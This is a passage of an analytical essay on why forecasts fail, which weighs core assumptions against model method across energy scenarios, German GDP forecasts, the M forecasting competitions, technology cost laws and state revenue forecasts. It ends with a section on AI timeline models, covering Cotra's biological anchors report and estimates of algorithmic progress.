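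They also considered the tight limits an important finding, because the limits meant that the world had few feasible ways to meet its energy needs. They argued that ordinary reactors would run short of uranium after 2020 or 2030 anyway, so the breeders' small cost advantage reflected a real scarcity.

Keepin had calculated what would happen in North America under the Low scenario if nuclear power cost 16 percent more and the ceiling on coal rose by 7 percent. He found that coal's share of electricity in 2030 would go from 8 to 85 percent and that nuclear power, which had supplied 77 percent, would disappear. In the most useful part of their reply, Häfele and Rogner reran MESSAGE with the same two changes. The table gives their results for 2030, in gigawatt-years of electricity.

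| Source | Original Low scenario | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 52 | 382 |
| Ordinary reactors | 190 | 123 |
| Breeder reactors | 301 | 37 |

Keepin's 7 percent referred to the total for all fifty years, but in 2030 alone his calculation needed a coal ceiling almost 40 percent higher than the original. Even with that ceiling, the model's solution included a small amount of nuclear power.

The correction weakens Keepin's example but supports his general point. With the smaller increase in coal, nuclear output still fell by about two-thirds and breeder output by almost 90 percent. A 16 percent error is easy to make when forecasting a cost fifty years ahead. As a defence, Häfele and Rogner said that the experts' real work was to choose the inputs. If so, the core assumptions produced the results and the models mainly served to check the arithmetic, which is close to Ascher's view.

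### The scenarios ten years later

Neither side could yet compare the inputs with what happened. A decade later, Schrattenholzer, a member of the original team, did so in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1992, reissued by IIASA in 1993). The paper used actual energy consumption up to 1990 and a poll of other energy analysts for later years.

The Low scenario had come close to actual consumption, while the High scenario was clearly too high. The designers had thought there was an even chance that consumption would fall between the two. The Low scenario projected world consumption of 13.4 billion tonnes of oil equivalent in 2020, only 5 percent above the poll's median. But its nuclear figure for that year was at least three times the median, and its natural gas figure was rather low. Neither difference was visible in the total. The poll was itself a set of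 forecasts, so agreement with it is weak evidence of accuracy after 1990.

The nuclear figure ranged from low to accurate during the 1980s, but it went wrong later because it extended the trend of the late 1970s far beyond 1990. Another group at IIASA had used a much simpler method, fitting S-shaped curves to the way one fuel had replaced another since the nineteenth century. Its results suggested that nuclear power had been growing faster than any earlier source of energy. Schrattenholzer regards this as a warning that the scenario team failed to appreciate. A second, simpler method might therefore have exposed a bad assumption that the more complex one could not.

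The evidence of assumption drag here is mixed. The team settled most of its inputs between 1976 and 1979, so the 1981 book did not reflect the second oil shock or the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. A revised scenario in 1983 dropped the High case and greatly reduced nuclear power, which is fairly quick for a large study. But that same year, Häfele was still presenting the old nuclear share as a robust result.

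Critics of the study did not necessarily have better numbers. Schrattenholzer points to a scenario by Goldemberg and coworkers in which the world used 7.9 billion tonnes of oil equivalent in 2020, less than the 8.3 billion it was already using in 1990. The comparison is a little unfair because Goldemberg and coworkers, like Lovins, were describing a future they considered desirable.

### German growth forecasts

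The IIASA dispute concerns a single study, but researchers have also tried to measure the role of wrong assumptions across hundreds of German GDP forecasts. Engelke and colleagues collected 1,390 forecasts of growth in the current or following year, made by 12 institutions for the years 1992 to 2018. About 620 came with published assumptions for the oil price, the dollar-euro exchange rate (earlier, dollar-mark), and world trade growth.

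The institutions do not explain in detail how they produce their forecasts, so nobody could rerun their models. Instead, the researchers estimated a regression:

squared GDP error = constant + b₁ × squared oil price error + b₂ × squared exchange rate error + b₃ × squared trade error + remainder

The three assumption errors explained 75 percent of the variation in the squared GDP errors. Trade mattered most, with an estimated b₃ of 0.083. If a forecaster missed world trade growth by 4.5 percentage points, about the standard deviation of these errors, the squared GDP error would rise by 0.083 × 4.5², or about 1.7. That is equivalent to missing GDP growth by 1.3 points.

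When the researchers then set all the assumption errors to zero, the root mean squared error fell from 1.52 to 1.13 percent. Squaring these figures gives mean squared errors of 2.31 and 1.28, a reduction of about 45 percent.

Correcting the assumptions would not necessarily reduce the average error by 75 percent, even though they explained 75 percent of the variation, because variation measures how much the errors differ from one another, not how large they are on average. Suppose four forecasts each have a squared error of 1 that has nothing to do with assumptions, and a wrong assumption adds 4 to one of them. The squared errors are then 1, 1, 1 and 5. The assumption explains all of the variation, but correcting it only halves the average, from 2 to 1.

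The two results also come from different versions of the regression. The 75 percent comes from the simple version above, while the reduction to 1.13 comes from one that also allows for the forecast horizon, the institution and the year. The second version attributes much of the error in years when every institution does badly to the year itself, and b₃ falls from 0.083 to 0.031. A miss of 4.5 points on trade is then equivalent to a miss of only 0.8 points on GDP growth.

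Which version is closer to the truth depends largely on how one interprets the 2009 recession, when world trade shrank by almost 13 percent. Forecasters may have got German growth wrong because they failed to foresee the collapse in trade. Or the financial crisis may have caused both errors, in which case a correct trade assumption would have helped less than the simple regression implies. Without the forecasts for 2009, b₃ drops from about 0.03 to 0.01. It also loses its statistical significance when the researchers allow for correlated errors among forecasts from the same institution or the same year. Engelke and colleagues say that their results show causation only if forecasters settle their assumptions before forecasting GDP.

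Assumptions seem to matter more at longer horizons. The researchers cite an evaluation of the European Commission's forecasts in which wrong assumptions accounted for more than half of the variance in year-ahead errors but had only a limited effect on current-year forecasts.

### Treating cause and effect more carefully

GDP forecasts can also influence the assumptions behind them. A forecaster who expects a weak German economy might lower the assumption for world trade to match. An ordinary regression cannot show which influenced the other.

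To get around this, Heinisch and colleagues used what economists call an instrument. They predicted each institution's error on world trade from the average error of all the other institutions for the same year and horizon, then tested whether this predicted part was correlated with larger GDP errors. One institution's opinion of the German economy should have little effect on its competitors' trade assumptions, so the predicted part should contain little reverse influence.

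The table compares the estimates of b₃ from the ordinary regression with those from the standard instrumental method, which vary with the choice of instrument.

| Version | Ordinary regression | With an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| No other controls | 0.083 | 0.105 to 0.109 |
| Allowing for the year | 0.037 | 0.137 to 0.156 |

Estimates that used machine learning to handle the controls were more scattered, but they were also mostly higher than those from the ordinary regression. When the researchers control for the year, the estimated effect of trade errors is about four times as large with an instrument as without one. This casts doubt on the low value behind the 1.13 percent figure. Correct assumptions might have removed more than 45 percent of the mean squared error, though the follow-up gives no new estimate of the reduction.

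The instrument does not solve the problem of 2009. The crisis surprised all the institutions at once, so the competitors' trade errors were large in the same year that GDP forecasts failed for other reasons. Controlling for the year should remove some of this effect, but probably not all, because forecasts made before and after the crisis began had very different errors for the same target year.

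The follow-up's results for oil are hard to interpret because the researchers describe them inconsistently. In discussing the results, they report a consistent effect, with larger oil price errors leading to larger GDP errors. In the conclusion, they say that larger oil price errors appeared to make GDP errors smaller in several versions, and they call the evidence inconclusive. They left the exchange rate out of this part of the analysis because they found no suitable instrument for it.

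These studies support Ascher's claim about core assumptions for forecasts one or two years ahead, at least for world trade, but they still don't separate model error from noise.

### Oil price forecasts made in 1980

Over a longer period, the model's share of the error can grow. *Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s* (Huntington, 1994) traced the errors in forecasts from 1980 to their sources. Up to 1986, most of the gap between forecast and actual prices came from the forecasters' GNP assumptions, which they had taken from outside their models, and from the supply of oil from non-OPEC countries. After 1986, the way the models misrepresented how demand adjusts to a change in price became a particular problem.

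The timing makes sense because people need years to replace cars, boilers and factories. Suppose a price rise lowers oil demand by 5 percent in the first year and by 30 percent after ten years. A model that has the first figure right but puts the second at 15 percent will look accurate at first. An analyst who reran it after three years would conclude that only the inputs needed correcting, and would discover the faulty equation much later.

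An error in assumed growth compounds over time, but so can an error in how a model represents people's response to prices. A longer horizon therefore does not always favor the view that assumptions matter more than method.

The supply of oil outside OPEC is also hard to classify. If a forecaster looked up the figure and entered it, it was a core assumption in the sense used here, because a colleague with another model could have used the same figure. If the model calculated supply from the price of oil, any error in the figure came partly from the model. Only GNP is clearly an input in both cases.

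### American energy forecasts in which errors cancelled

The EIA's yearly energy outlook also relies on oil price paths and GDP projections that others developed, according to its *AEO Retrospective 2025* (2026). The agency describes its projections as what could happen under specific assumptions, and it publishes those assumptions so readers can check them.

In the older outlooks, errors in GDP mostly did not carry straight through to energy use. O'Neill and Desai (2005), in *Accuracy of past projections of US energy consumption*, examined the agency's projections from 1982 to 2000 and found that they tended to underestimate consumption. American forecasters in the early 1970s had made the opposite error, so anyone who still expected overestimates would have corrected in the wrong direction.

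The agency's own figures suggest how errors in the parts affected the whole. In a review of its past outlooks, EIA (2005) reported average errors, regardless of direction, of roughly 5.6 percent for GDP and 5.7 percent for energy use per dollar of GDP. Energy use is the product of the two. If their errors had been unrelated, energy use would typically have been off by about 8 percent:

√(5.6² + 5.7²) ≈ 8.0

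The average error for carbon dioxide emissions, which depend mainly on the country's energy use, was only about 2.5 percent. The comparison is rough because errors in the fuel mix also affect emissions, but an error that small is hard to explain unless the errors in GDP and in energy per dollar largely offset each other.

In such a case, correcting GDP alone could make the energy forecast worse. But offsetting errors can also come from a single mistake, because analysts calculate energy per dollar by dividing energy use by GDP. Suppose the agency had forecast energy use correctly by counting houses, cars and factories, and had paid little attention to GDP. If its GDP figure was 6 percent too high, its energy per dollar would come out about 6 percent too low, and correcting GDP would have changed the energy forecast very little.

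A split of this kind therefore shows where errors appear, but only a rerun shows what the model would have forecast with a different input. The agency's outlook offers a partial substitute, because alongside its reference case it publishes cases with higher and lower economic growth, produced by the same model. Years later, an analyst can find the case whose growth rate was closest to the actual rate. If that case's energy forecast was less accurate than the reference case's, the error in the reference case's growth rate was probably offsetting some other error.

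## Contests between forecasting methods

Contests test different methods on the same data, unlike reruns, which change a model's inputs. Simple methods mostly did best in early contests, which is consistent with Ascher's low opinion of complex models, but more elaborate methods won the large contests of 2018 and 2020. Nearly all of these contests cover horizons of a few weeks to a few years, and there is little evidence on longer horizons.

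### What econometricians believed

In *Forecasting with Econometric Methods*, Armstrong (1978) compared what econometricians believed with what published studies had found. In late 1975 he sent a questionnaire to 56 experts, and 21 completed it. Of these, 95 percent thought econometric methods, which forecast from estimated causal relationships, were more accurate in the short term than alternatives such as expert judgment or extrapolation. Seventy-two percent thought complex econometric methods were more accurate than simple ones, and 9 percent disagreed.

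Published studies gave little support to the claims that econometric methods or more complex methods forecast more accurately. In 16 comparisons of genuine short-term forecasts, the econometric method was more accurate six times, less accurate seven times and no different three times. Complex methods did better than simpler ones in four of 11 studies and worse in seven, and none of the 11 found a statistically significant advantage for complexity.

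The results on complexity are less relevant to Ascher's subjects than they seem. Ten of the eleven studies involved predicting things like students' grades, the success of job applicants or psychiatric ratings. Most of these tested whether estimating a separate weight for each predictor works better than counting them all equally. Only one study compared economic forecasts, and in that study the larger models did better.

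Armstrong also mentioned, in a footnote, three studies of long-range economic forecasts. Econometric methods won in all three, which fits the later survey where they won fifteen of twenty. These studies are some of the best early evidence that method matters at long horizons. But a forecaster who extends a trend line assumes that growth will continue at its old rate, while one who uses an econometric model can enter a different rate. The econometric forecasts may therefore have won partly because they used better assumptions about income or prices.

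### The first competitions

In 1979 the forecasting researchers Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tested many methods on 111 time series. Simple methods beat ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own recent values and recent forecast errors. The result, reported in their paper *Accuracy of Forecasting*, was controversial at the Royal Statistical Society because many statisticians preferred ARIMA models. The statistician Chris Chatfield suggested that the two researchers were not skilled enough with ARIMA. According to Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, Makridakis and Hibon responded by organising a larger test that anyone could enter.

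In the M competitions, named after Makridakis, the organisers hold back the end of each time series, entrants forecast it from the earlier part, and the organisers score the results. The first competition, published in 1982, used 1,001 economic, industrial and demographic series, the longest of which had only 132 observations. The forecasts went up to eighteen months ahead for monthly data and six years for annual data. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* notes that no data on causes were available, so all 21 methods extrapolated each series from its own past.

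Sophisticated methods were not reliably more accurate than simple ones. Averaging the forecasts of several methods beat the individual methods on average. The ranking of methods also changed with the forecast horizon and the way the organisers measured error.

Exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data had the lowest average percentage error. It estimates the level of a series using the updating rule with K from the theory of slow revision, then forecasts that the series will stay at that level.

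*Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) gives two reasons why simple methods did so well. Complex models often fit accidental features of the past, and they lose more accuracy when the process behind the data changes. The first reason concerns method, but the second has more to do with assumption drag. Exponential smoothing drops an old level as new figures arrive, while a model fitted to the whole history may keep returning to it. The simple method may therefore have won because its assumption about the level was more current. The competition could not show how much each reason contributed.

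Makridakis and Hibon thought their third competition, with 3,003 series, confirmed these findings. Hyndman points out that neither of its two best methods was obviously simple. One was a commercial program that chose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA models. The other, the Theta method, looked complicated, but researchers later showed it was equivalent to averaging a straight trend line and a form of exponential smoothing.

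### How much did methods improve?

Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos also ran leading methods from the first, third and fourth competitions on the data from all three. The table gives each method's error relative to the typical error of a simple no-change rule on the earlier part of the series. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | First competition | Third competition | Fourth competition |
|---|---|---|---|
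| No change from the latest figure | 1.79 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| Exponential smoothing, seasonally adjusted (best in the first) | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
| Theta (best in the third) | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 1.32 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| FFORMA (second in the fourth) | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

FFORMA, which averages several methods using weights chosen by machine learning, had errors 12 to 17 percent smaller than those of the first competition's winner. Averaging two standard methods achieved most of that gain. Researchers had also been able to study the older data for years while developing newer methods, so the improvement may be smaller on fresh data.

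The choice of error measure still matters. Theta's average percentage error on the first competition's data was 20.3 percent, worse than the 17.7 percent for a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast.

### Machine learning starts to win

In the fourth competition, M4, which ended in 2018 and used 100,000 series, complexity helped most when it built on simple methods. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical ones, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was almost 10 percent more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, an average of simple methods. The six entrants that used machine learning alone all did worse than the benchmark, and only one of them beat the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast.

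In the fifth competition, M5, machine learning won outright. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the design. Walmart provided daily sales of 3,049 products in ten American stores, which the organisers grouped into 42,840 series by product, store and state. Teams received 1,913 days of history, along with data on prices, promotions and special events. They could test their methods on the next 28 days and see their scores on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking used the 28 days after that.

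All of the top 50 methods in the M5 forecasting competition used machine learning, according to *A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024). *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) reports that the winning entries beat the best benchmarks by more than 20 percent. Several top teams used LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

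Machine learning suited these data because the series were closely related. One product's sales history includes few Christmases, but a model trained on thousands of products can learn how holidays generally affect sales. M4's series were mostly unrelated, so a model could learn less about one series from the others.

Of these contests, this one gives the strongest evidence that method matters. Every team had data up to the same day, so none could win by having more recent figures. But the most accurate benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing, used only past sales, so some of the 20 percent may have come from the data on prices and promotions, which are inputs rather than method.

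The usual ranking of two methods can also reverse in a single test period. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) averaged LightGBM's forecasts with those of another machine-learning model, and the average was usually more accurate than LightGBM alone. But over the final 28 days of M5, the average had an error score of 0.565, compared with 0.551 for LightGBM alone.

### Large pretrained models

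Some newer methods need no training on the series they forecast. Developers train a large neural network on many other series, and users then give it the past values of the series they want to forecast. In August 2026 Google released TimesFM-3, which has about 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion data points.

Such models are hard to test because their training data may already include the test data. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a finding that only about 6 percent of 401 datasets used to evaluate these models had never appeared in any model's training data. They avoided the problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes, some seasonal, some with a sudden break, and some growing towards a ceiling. Each method forecast the next twelve steps.

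TimesFM-3 was the most accurate method in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and series length, and classical methods were the most accurate in the other 20. TimesFM-3 won 11 of the significant comparisons with automatic ARIMA, the strongest classical method, and lost 9. Its main strength was that its error never exceeded 1.31 times that of the best method, whereas every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best error in at least one combination.

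Classical methods failed worst when they had only 24 months of seasonal data. On series generated by an exponential smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing made 2.7 times the error of a rule that repeated last year's figures. The program couldn't detect the seasonal pattern from two years of data, so it left it out. The right type of model is little help without enough data to fit it. With at least four years of data, automatic ARIMA was 21 to 24 percent more accurate than TimesFM-3 on one of the seasonal processes.

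The series with a break are the most relevant to assumption drag. Ebrahim and colleagues added a large jump to the series 70 percent of the way through the history, then checked how well each method forecast from the new level. TimesFM-3 did mildly better than the classical methods, and its forecast ranges were about half as wide. But the jump was ten times the typical noise, so the test did not measure how well the methods decide whether a change is real, which is the hard part.

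TimesFM-3's advantage also shrank on real data. On 101 macroeconomic series that postdate its documented training data, its accuracy did not differ statistically from that of classical methods. On 1,000 monthly series from M4, it did about as well as the entries that ranked fifth to seventh in 2018.

### From 28 days to twenty years

These contests show that the choice of method can change accuracy by 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes by much more. But they cannot establish whether method matters more than core assumptions, because the organisers of the early contests concealed what each series measured, which left entrants with almost no basis for assumptions about things like fertility or oil prices.

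The forecast horizon is another problem, because the error from a wrong growth rate compounds. A method that cuts random error by a sixth could easily win a one-year contest. Over twenty years, the same gain would be hard to notice next to the error from a growth rate that was a few percentage points too high.

The ranking of methods can also change at longer horizons. When Ebrahim and colleagues extended their test to steps 25 to 48, the three pretrained models they ran forecast a decline in series that were levelling off near a ceiling. On the other processes, automatic ARIMA now had a smaller worst-case error than the pretrained models. The pretrained models had not shown this weakness over twelve steps.

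Long-range forecasters also have far less data to learn from. M5's teams could practise on many 28-day periods and thousands of products, while fifty years of national energy data contain only two separate twenty-year periods. Averaging errors over many series hides the large errors that a shock causes in a few of them, but a government planning power stations has only one national forecast to rely on.

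Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends testing methods in conditions that resemble the real problem and criticises the first M competition for combining monthly, quarterly and annual errors in some of its results. Armstrong also cites a study that comes a little closer to long-range forecasting, in which Schnaars (1984) used 98 annual series to forecast sales of consumer products up to five years ahead. Schnaars found that assuming no change was as accurate as any of five other extrapolation methods.

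### Longer horizons: population and reviews of complexity

Demographers debated simple and complex models in a 1995 issue of *Mathematical Population Studies*. Rogers questioned the claim that simple growth formulas forecast total population better than detailed models. Ahlburg thought there was too little evidence to favour either in general, and suggested combining them. Long argued that official forecasts also have to be useful, which requires figures by age and sex that a formula for total population cannot supply.

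Population forecasts are a poor test of method because the cohort-component method adds almost no error of its own. Whether it beats a simple growth formula seems to depend on the assumed birth rates, which probably explains why official forecasts beat simple rules internationally but often did worse in the United States.

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus Complex Forecasting*, reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons. None of the papers favoured complexity on balance, and in the 25 with suitable figures, complex methods had 27 percent more error on average. The review is the broadest support for Ascher's doubts about sophistication, but it came out before M4 and M5 and covered many subjects and horizons. It also counted a method as simple if its users could understand it, so a simple method could include a good deal of expert knowledge. The average does not show how often simple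 methods won because they used better assumptions.

### Longer horizons: technology

For technology, the evidence favours quantitative methods over expert opinion. Fye and colleagues (2013) also examined nine features of the technology forecasts they scored, and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were better at predicting when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all.

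Method may not explain the whole difference. Analysts can extrapolate a trend only where somebody has measured one, and technologies with long, steady records are probably easier to forecast. An extrapolation also has to start from data, while an expert can rely on an impression that is several years old.

Nagy and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, made a fairer comparison by testing several formulas on the same 62 technologies. They placed themselves at successive dates in the past, fitted each formula to the data up to then and compared its predictions with later costs. The two best-known formulas were

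Wright's law: cost = A × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−ct)

Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, while under the version of Moore's law applied to cost, it falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

The two laws performed so similarly because production tended to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady continuous rate g, they give the same forecast, with c equal to b times g. For example, if cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, and that doubling takes three years, both laws forecast that cost will fall by about 7.2 percent a year.

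Now suppose growth slows and a doubling takes six years. Moore's law, with its old rate, puts the cost after twenty years at 23 percent of its starting level. Wright's law puts it at 48 percent, but only if the forecaster knows that production has slowed. A forecaster who uses Wright's law but still expects a doubling every three years will also get 23 percent. In this example, the core assumption about production matters more than the choice of law. The error can also run the other way. A forecaster who assumed that solar installations would stay flat would have underestimated how fast panels would get cheaper, even with the right formula.

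Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, tested both laws against surveys of experts by comparing forecasts from various years with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The laws' middle estimates were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the laws' ranges contained the actual cost much more often.

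This is good evidence for the formulas, although it covers only six technologies, and the experts could have seen much of the same past data. The experts may have discounted a trend that the formulas continued. If so, the formulas were more accurate partly because they relied on a better assumption. The better method reduced the error, but nearly all the forecasts from both groups still underestimated progress, which Meng and colleagues think was likely due to structural change in the energy sector.

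### A defence of complex models

Poor track records are one reason critics doubt complex models. In *How Computational Models Predict the Behavior of Complex Systems*, Symons and Boschetti (2012) reply to several critics, including Ascher. They argue that anyone who makes a deliberate choice has to predict its consequences somehow, so a model should be compared with the other available ways of predicting rather than rejected for being inexact.

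Symons and Boschetti consider a model useful if it rules out some possible futures. Forecasters cannot say exactly how hot El Paso will be on a day in August, but residents can safely ignore the chance of frozen pipes. Models may also reveal possibilities that nobody had considered. Their predictions hold only under stated conditions, but Symons and Boschetti say the same of most sciences outside fundamental physics.

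They also reject the common defense that a model that predicts poorly can still teach people how a system works. A flight simulator trains pilots well only if it behaves like a real aircraft. They are stricter here than Ascher, who saw uses for complex models despite their unremarkable accuracy.

Symons and Boschetti's argument gives a sensible standard for judging models but does not show that complex models meet it. They assume a model that represents its subject well, and they offer no track records. Ruling out futures can also do harm when a core assumption is wrong. American energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the range of 1970s forecasts, so a planner who trusted that range would have ruled out roughly what happened. A model can reliably show which futures to rule out only if it includes cases where its core assumptions fail.

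### Questioning assumptions

Forecasters can test some assumptions before they know the outcome. Armstrong describes a model that predicted a drink's market share from its advertising. The model assumed that people's choice of brand did not depend on the brand they had bought before. When asked, the company's product managers called this unreasonable. Armstrong suggests anonymous surveys in which experts choose between alternative assumptions, and recommends estimating important numbers in several ways. For a forecast of camera and film sales, estimates from four sources of how much a 1 percent rise in income would increase sales ranged from 0.9 to 1.6 percent, and Armstrong used 1.3 percent.

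American state governments offer a larger test, because they forecast tax revenue every year or two and soon learn how large their errors were. Bretschneider and colleagues analysed surveys of the states in *Political and organizational influences on the accuracy of forecasting state government revenues* (1989). According to Armstrong, they found that states with a formal process for questioning assumptions made more accurate forecasts.

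According to the study's own summary, accuracy improved when competing agencies made independent forecasts, and improved further when the state had a formal procedure for combining them. Officials who have to reconcile two forecasts will probably ask why they differ, and so examine the assumptions. But averaging forecasts can also cancel errors without anyone questioning the assumptions. The study is therefore better evidence for competing forecasts than for questioning assumptions.

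It also found that states forecast more accurately with simple regressions or judgment than with econometric models or extrapolations of a single series. Forecasts were less accurate in states where one party or ideology dominated and in states that used outside expert advisers. The advice itself may not have reduced accuracy, since states whose revenue was hard to forecast may have been more likely to hire advisers.

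Later evidence on these procedures is weaker. *An empirical examination of bias in revenue forecasts by state governments* (1989) found no systematic relationship between forecast errors and states' political and institutional arrangements. In *State Tax Revenue Forecasting Accuracy* (2014), Boyd and Dadayan used data from 1987 to 2013 and found very little connection between accuracy and consensus forecasting, in which the governor's office and the legislature agree on one number. They still considered the general evidence for combining forecasts overwhelming. They noted that reaching a consensus takes time, so the forecast may be older by the time the state uses it.

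Some states finished their forecasts two weeks before the budget year began, and others more than thirty weeks before. After allowing for how difficult each state's revenue was to predict, Boyd and Dadayan found that each additional ten weeks between the forecast and the budget year was associated with about half a percentage point more error. That is substantial compared with the typical error of 2.3 percent for sales tax and 4.4 percent for personal income tax. An earlier forecast has both older assumptions and a longer horizon, and the study cannot separate their effects, but a state can reduce both by preparing its forecast later.

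Updating more often during the year showed no such benefit, but Boyd and Dadayan measured errors in the forecast behind the adopted budget, which updates made after the budget passed could not improve.

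## AI timeline models and the inputs that drive them

An AI timeline model estimates when AI will reach a given level of capability, such as doing all the work of AI researchers. Most of these models extend a few growth rates until the total crosses a threshold, so the growth rates and the threshold determine the date. Keepin reproduced much of the IIASA energy study with a hand calculator, and a reader can do something similar with the best-known AI timeline model of the early 2020s.

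### Cotra's biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out to estimate when someone would build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, released a long report with a model written in Python and a tool that let readers compare their own values for its parameters. The model has four main components:

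- the amount of computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020
- how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount
- how quickly computation gets cheaper
- how much developers are willing to spend on computation

Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

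Nobody could measure how many FLOP transformative AI would take, so Cotra estimated the number from several comparisons with biology, called "anchors". Some started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in the length of the tasks the AI would have to learn from, which ranged from seconds to years. Another added up the computation in animals' nervous systems over all of evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90 percent of the probability over the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

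*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) later summarised the model's forecast as about a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median date of about 2050.

The anchors had little effect on the forecast, though they drew much of the criticism. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, found that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor based on the human brain and tasks of hours to days hardly changes the forecast date.

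Cotra said in the report that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who had retrained image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than the 2012 one to reach the same score, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

Cotra then chose a slower rate. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, but that nobody could yet do that for transformative AI, which might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Astral Codex Ten puts her final assumption at about 1.3-fold a year, or a halving time of about 32 months. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this estimate and expected many readers to change it.

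Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was a core assumption but not a case of assumption drag. The paper by Hernandez and Brown was new, and Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure such progress, which mostly predated modern AI. She used her own judgment to depart from the latest data, and adjusted her estimate in the wrong direction.

### From growth rate to date

Timeline modellers often multiply physical computation by the efficiency of the algorithms and call the result effective compute. Suppose effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10¹⁰ before transformative AI arrives. Suppose also that physical compute grows fourfold a year, which is at the low end of the rate that Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. If algorithms improve a-fold a year,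 the wait is

years = 10 / log₁₀(4 × a)

Raising Cotra's 1.3-fold figure to sixfold increases the annual growth in effective compute from 5.2-fold to 24-fold and shortens the wait from about 14 years to about 7.

An error in the threshold would have to be huge to have the same effect. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, the required growth would have to be about 65,000 times smaller to bring the date forward by those seven years. An anchor that is ten times too high would therefore make the forecast date only a year or so too late.

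### How fast do algorithms improve?

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first put 179 AI models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores on 38 tests. Then they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains for each unit increase in ln(FLOP), the natural log of its computation, and b is the quality of its algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of LLaMA models, because the models within a family share the same algorithms and data but differ in computation. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. After a year, developers could therefore reach the same capability with ln(FLOP) lower by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, which means using about one-sixth of the computation.

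The k in this calculation is based on only twelve models, four from each family. The estimated rate of algorithmic improvement also depends heavily on the family used, at fourfold a year with LLaMA 2 and twentyfold with LLaMA 3.1. In the example above, the wait would be 8 years at the first rate and 5 years at the second. Ho and colleagues say the true rate could be anywhere from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

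Other estimates vary just as much. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts an older estimate of threefold progress a year, from a 2024 paper that covered pre-training up to 2023, with 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. The higher range includes gains from later stages of training. It also measures a slightly different quantity, the yearly fall in the minimum compute needed to match an existing level of capability. A developer trying to reach a new level may not gain as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts progress at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that the estimates rely on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions.

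The table shows the wait in the example at each rate.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Source of the rate | Years until effective compute has grown 10¹⁰-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 14.0 |
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown's image models | 12.0 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 paper on pre-training | 9.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 7.2 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 5.5 |
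| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 4.2 |

Part of the disagreement is about what algorithmic progress means. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵, so the measured gain depends on the scale of the training run. A model that multiplies two separate growth rates, like the one above, treats such gains as if they would have arrived without the bigger computers.

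### Anthropic's disclosure

Measured rates of algorithmic progress also depend on how much compute developers used, which AI companies usually keep secret. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

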